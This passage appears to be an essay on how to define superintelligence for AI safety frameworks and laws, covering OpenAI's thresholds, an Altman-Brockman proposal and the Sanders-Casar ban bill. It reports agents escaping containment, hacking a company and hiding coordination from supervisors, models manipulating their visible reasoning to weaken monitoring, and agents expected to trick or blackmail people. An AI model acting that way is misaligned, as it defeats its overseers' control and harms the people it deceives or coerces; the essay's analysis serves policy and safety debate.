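Splitting the work among many systems doesn't make it safe, either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to each other that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Drexler could answer that these were agents that could pursue a goal by many routes, not limited services. But investigators had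 to study the group's behavior, which tests of each agent alone could have missed.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use lists of abilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" level in self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Neither threshold requires anyone to decide how intelligent the model is.

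Someone still has to choose what goes on the list. That version of OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September of the same year. Some of the criteria also still compare machines with humans. The other way for a system to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to be a "superhuman" research scientist, although this compares it with people in only one profession.

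In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives a good reason for using such lists. He says machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and an AI could be very useful or very dangerous if it surpassed enough of our abilities, even if it didn't surpass all of them. He wants governments or other outside bodies to turn commitments like OpenAI's framework into required standards.

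### The Altman and Brockman proposal

Less than three months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits seem to need exactly the comparison that Pachocki ruled out. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards to pass each one.

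Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is useful only for comparing models with each other, since even a small version of GPT-3 scored better on it than people do.

The proposal also has a part that doesn't require comparing models with people. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which a company can investigate. OpenAI has relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, and Pachocki says that this is becoming less dependable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. A rule based on monitoring could therefore stop a company even if people disagreed about how intelligent its model was.

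In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a limit that changes is still a limit while it lasts. But according to Constantin, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

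OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) also described superintelligence as systems that would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. A more recent OpenAI definition, quoted by gentic.news, is AI that outperforms "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". If those people can use the same AI, the AI can outperform them only when their contributions make the result worse, as can happen in chess.

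### Legal definitions

Chalmers points out that arguments about words matter when someone has to decide whether a person broke the law. A judge applying a ban on superintelligence can't drop the word, as a philosopher can, because the judge has to decide what the ban covers.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reports that they want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The description works well enough for a petition,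 but as a legal test it would miss an AI that was superb at hacking, strategy and weapons design but worse than humans at many other tasks.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), introduced in September 2026, has the opposite problem. It would ban any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the bill's wording is much broader. It covers a system that only matches human performance, and does so across a broad range of tasks rather than nearly all of them.

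That makes the bill's "superintelligence" no more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Today's best models match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming, translation and many other tasks, so a court could reasonably find that they already qualify. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the bill with Bernie Sanders, said it would not pause all AI systems. But the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so developers would want to know which systems the bill covers.

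The bill also bans systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This clause doesn't mention intelligence and comes much closer to what people fear. But only a successful attempt would prove conclusively that a system had this ability. "Undermining" a government could also mean something as ordinary as spreading false stories before an election.

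Evidence about particular abilities could help with this, and the bill makes some use of it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Weapons experts can test whether an AI gives useful help with a weapon. Deception is too common to be a good threshold, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, could persuade people to give wrong quiz answers. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress, but any later bill like it will have to solve the same problems.

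Another approach is to measure what goes into a system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An auditor can count operations far more easily than measure abilities. But better training methods let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so systems below a fixed limit become more capable every year. The bill allows the government to propose a new definition.

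That bill counts operations but still compares AI systems with people. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the government would also have to assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work alone for long periods and modify themselves to escape control. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the House of Representatives, refers to people even in defining ordinary AI, part of which it describes as systems "designed to think or act like a human".

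### Do the abilities have to arrive together?

A defender of the word "intelligence" can reply that we still need the concept after replacing the word with a list of abilities. To predict that a machine will escape human control, we need to know whether it will have several dangerous abilities at once. A machine that can hack but can't plan is a tool for criminals, and people could easily catch one that plans but can't deceive them. The claim that these abilities tend to come together is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

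Whether the abilities arrive together makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose that escaping control takes hacking, deception, long-term planning and learning from mistakes, and that next year's best model has a 50% chance of being good enough at each. The chance that it is good enough at all four is about 6% (0.5⁴) if the abilities are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together. We can't tell from a list of abilities which figure is closer to the truth.

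This is a strong objection to treating a list of abilities as a forecast. We can still avoid the single word "intelligence", because we can test the claim that these four abilities tend to arrive together. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which supports the claim. But the same models can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at learning on the job, so the connection is far from perfect.

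Some dangers don't require one system to have all the abilities. A person who wants to release a pathogen can supply the motive and planning themselves, using a machine only for the biology. Several agents can divide a task. Pachocki expects some agents to get people's help by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. Thresholds on single abilities make sense for these cases, even if abilities don't rise together.

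The abilities may also arrive together because companies want to sell them together, which is a simpler explanation than a common mental capacity. A customer who hires an AI agent to run a project needs it to plan, use computers, deal with people and recover from mistakes, so developers are training the same systems to do all of these things. Each ability also makes the others more useful.
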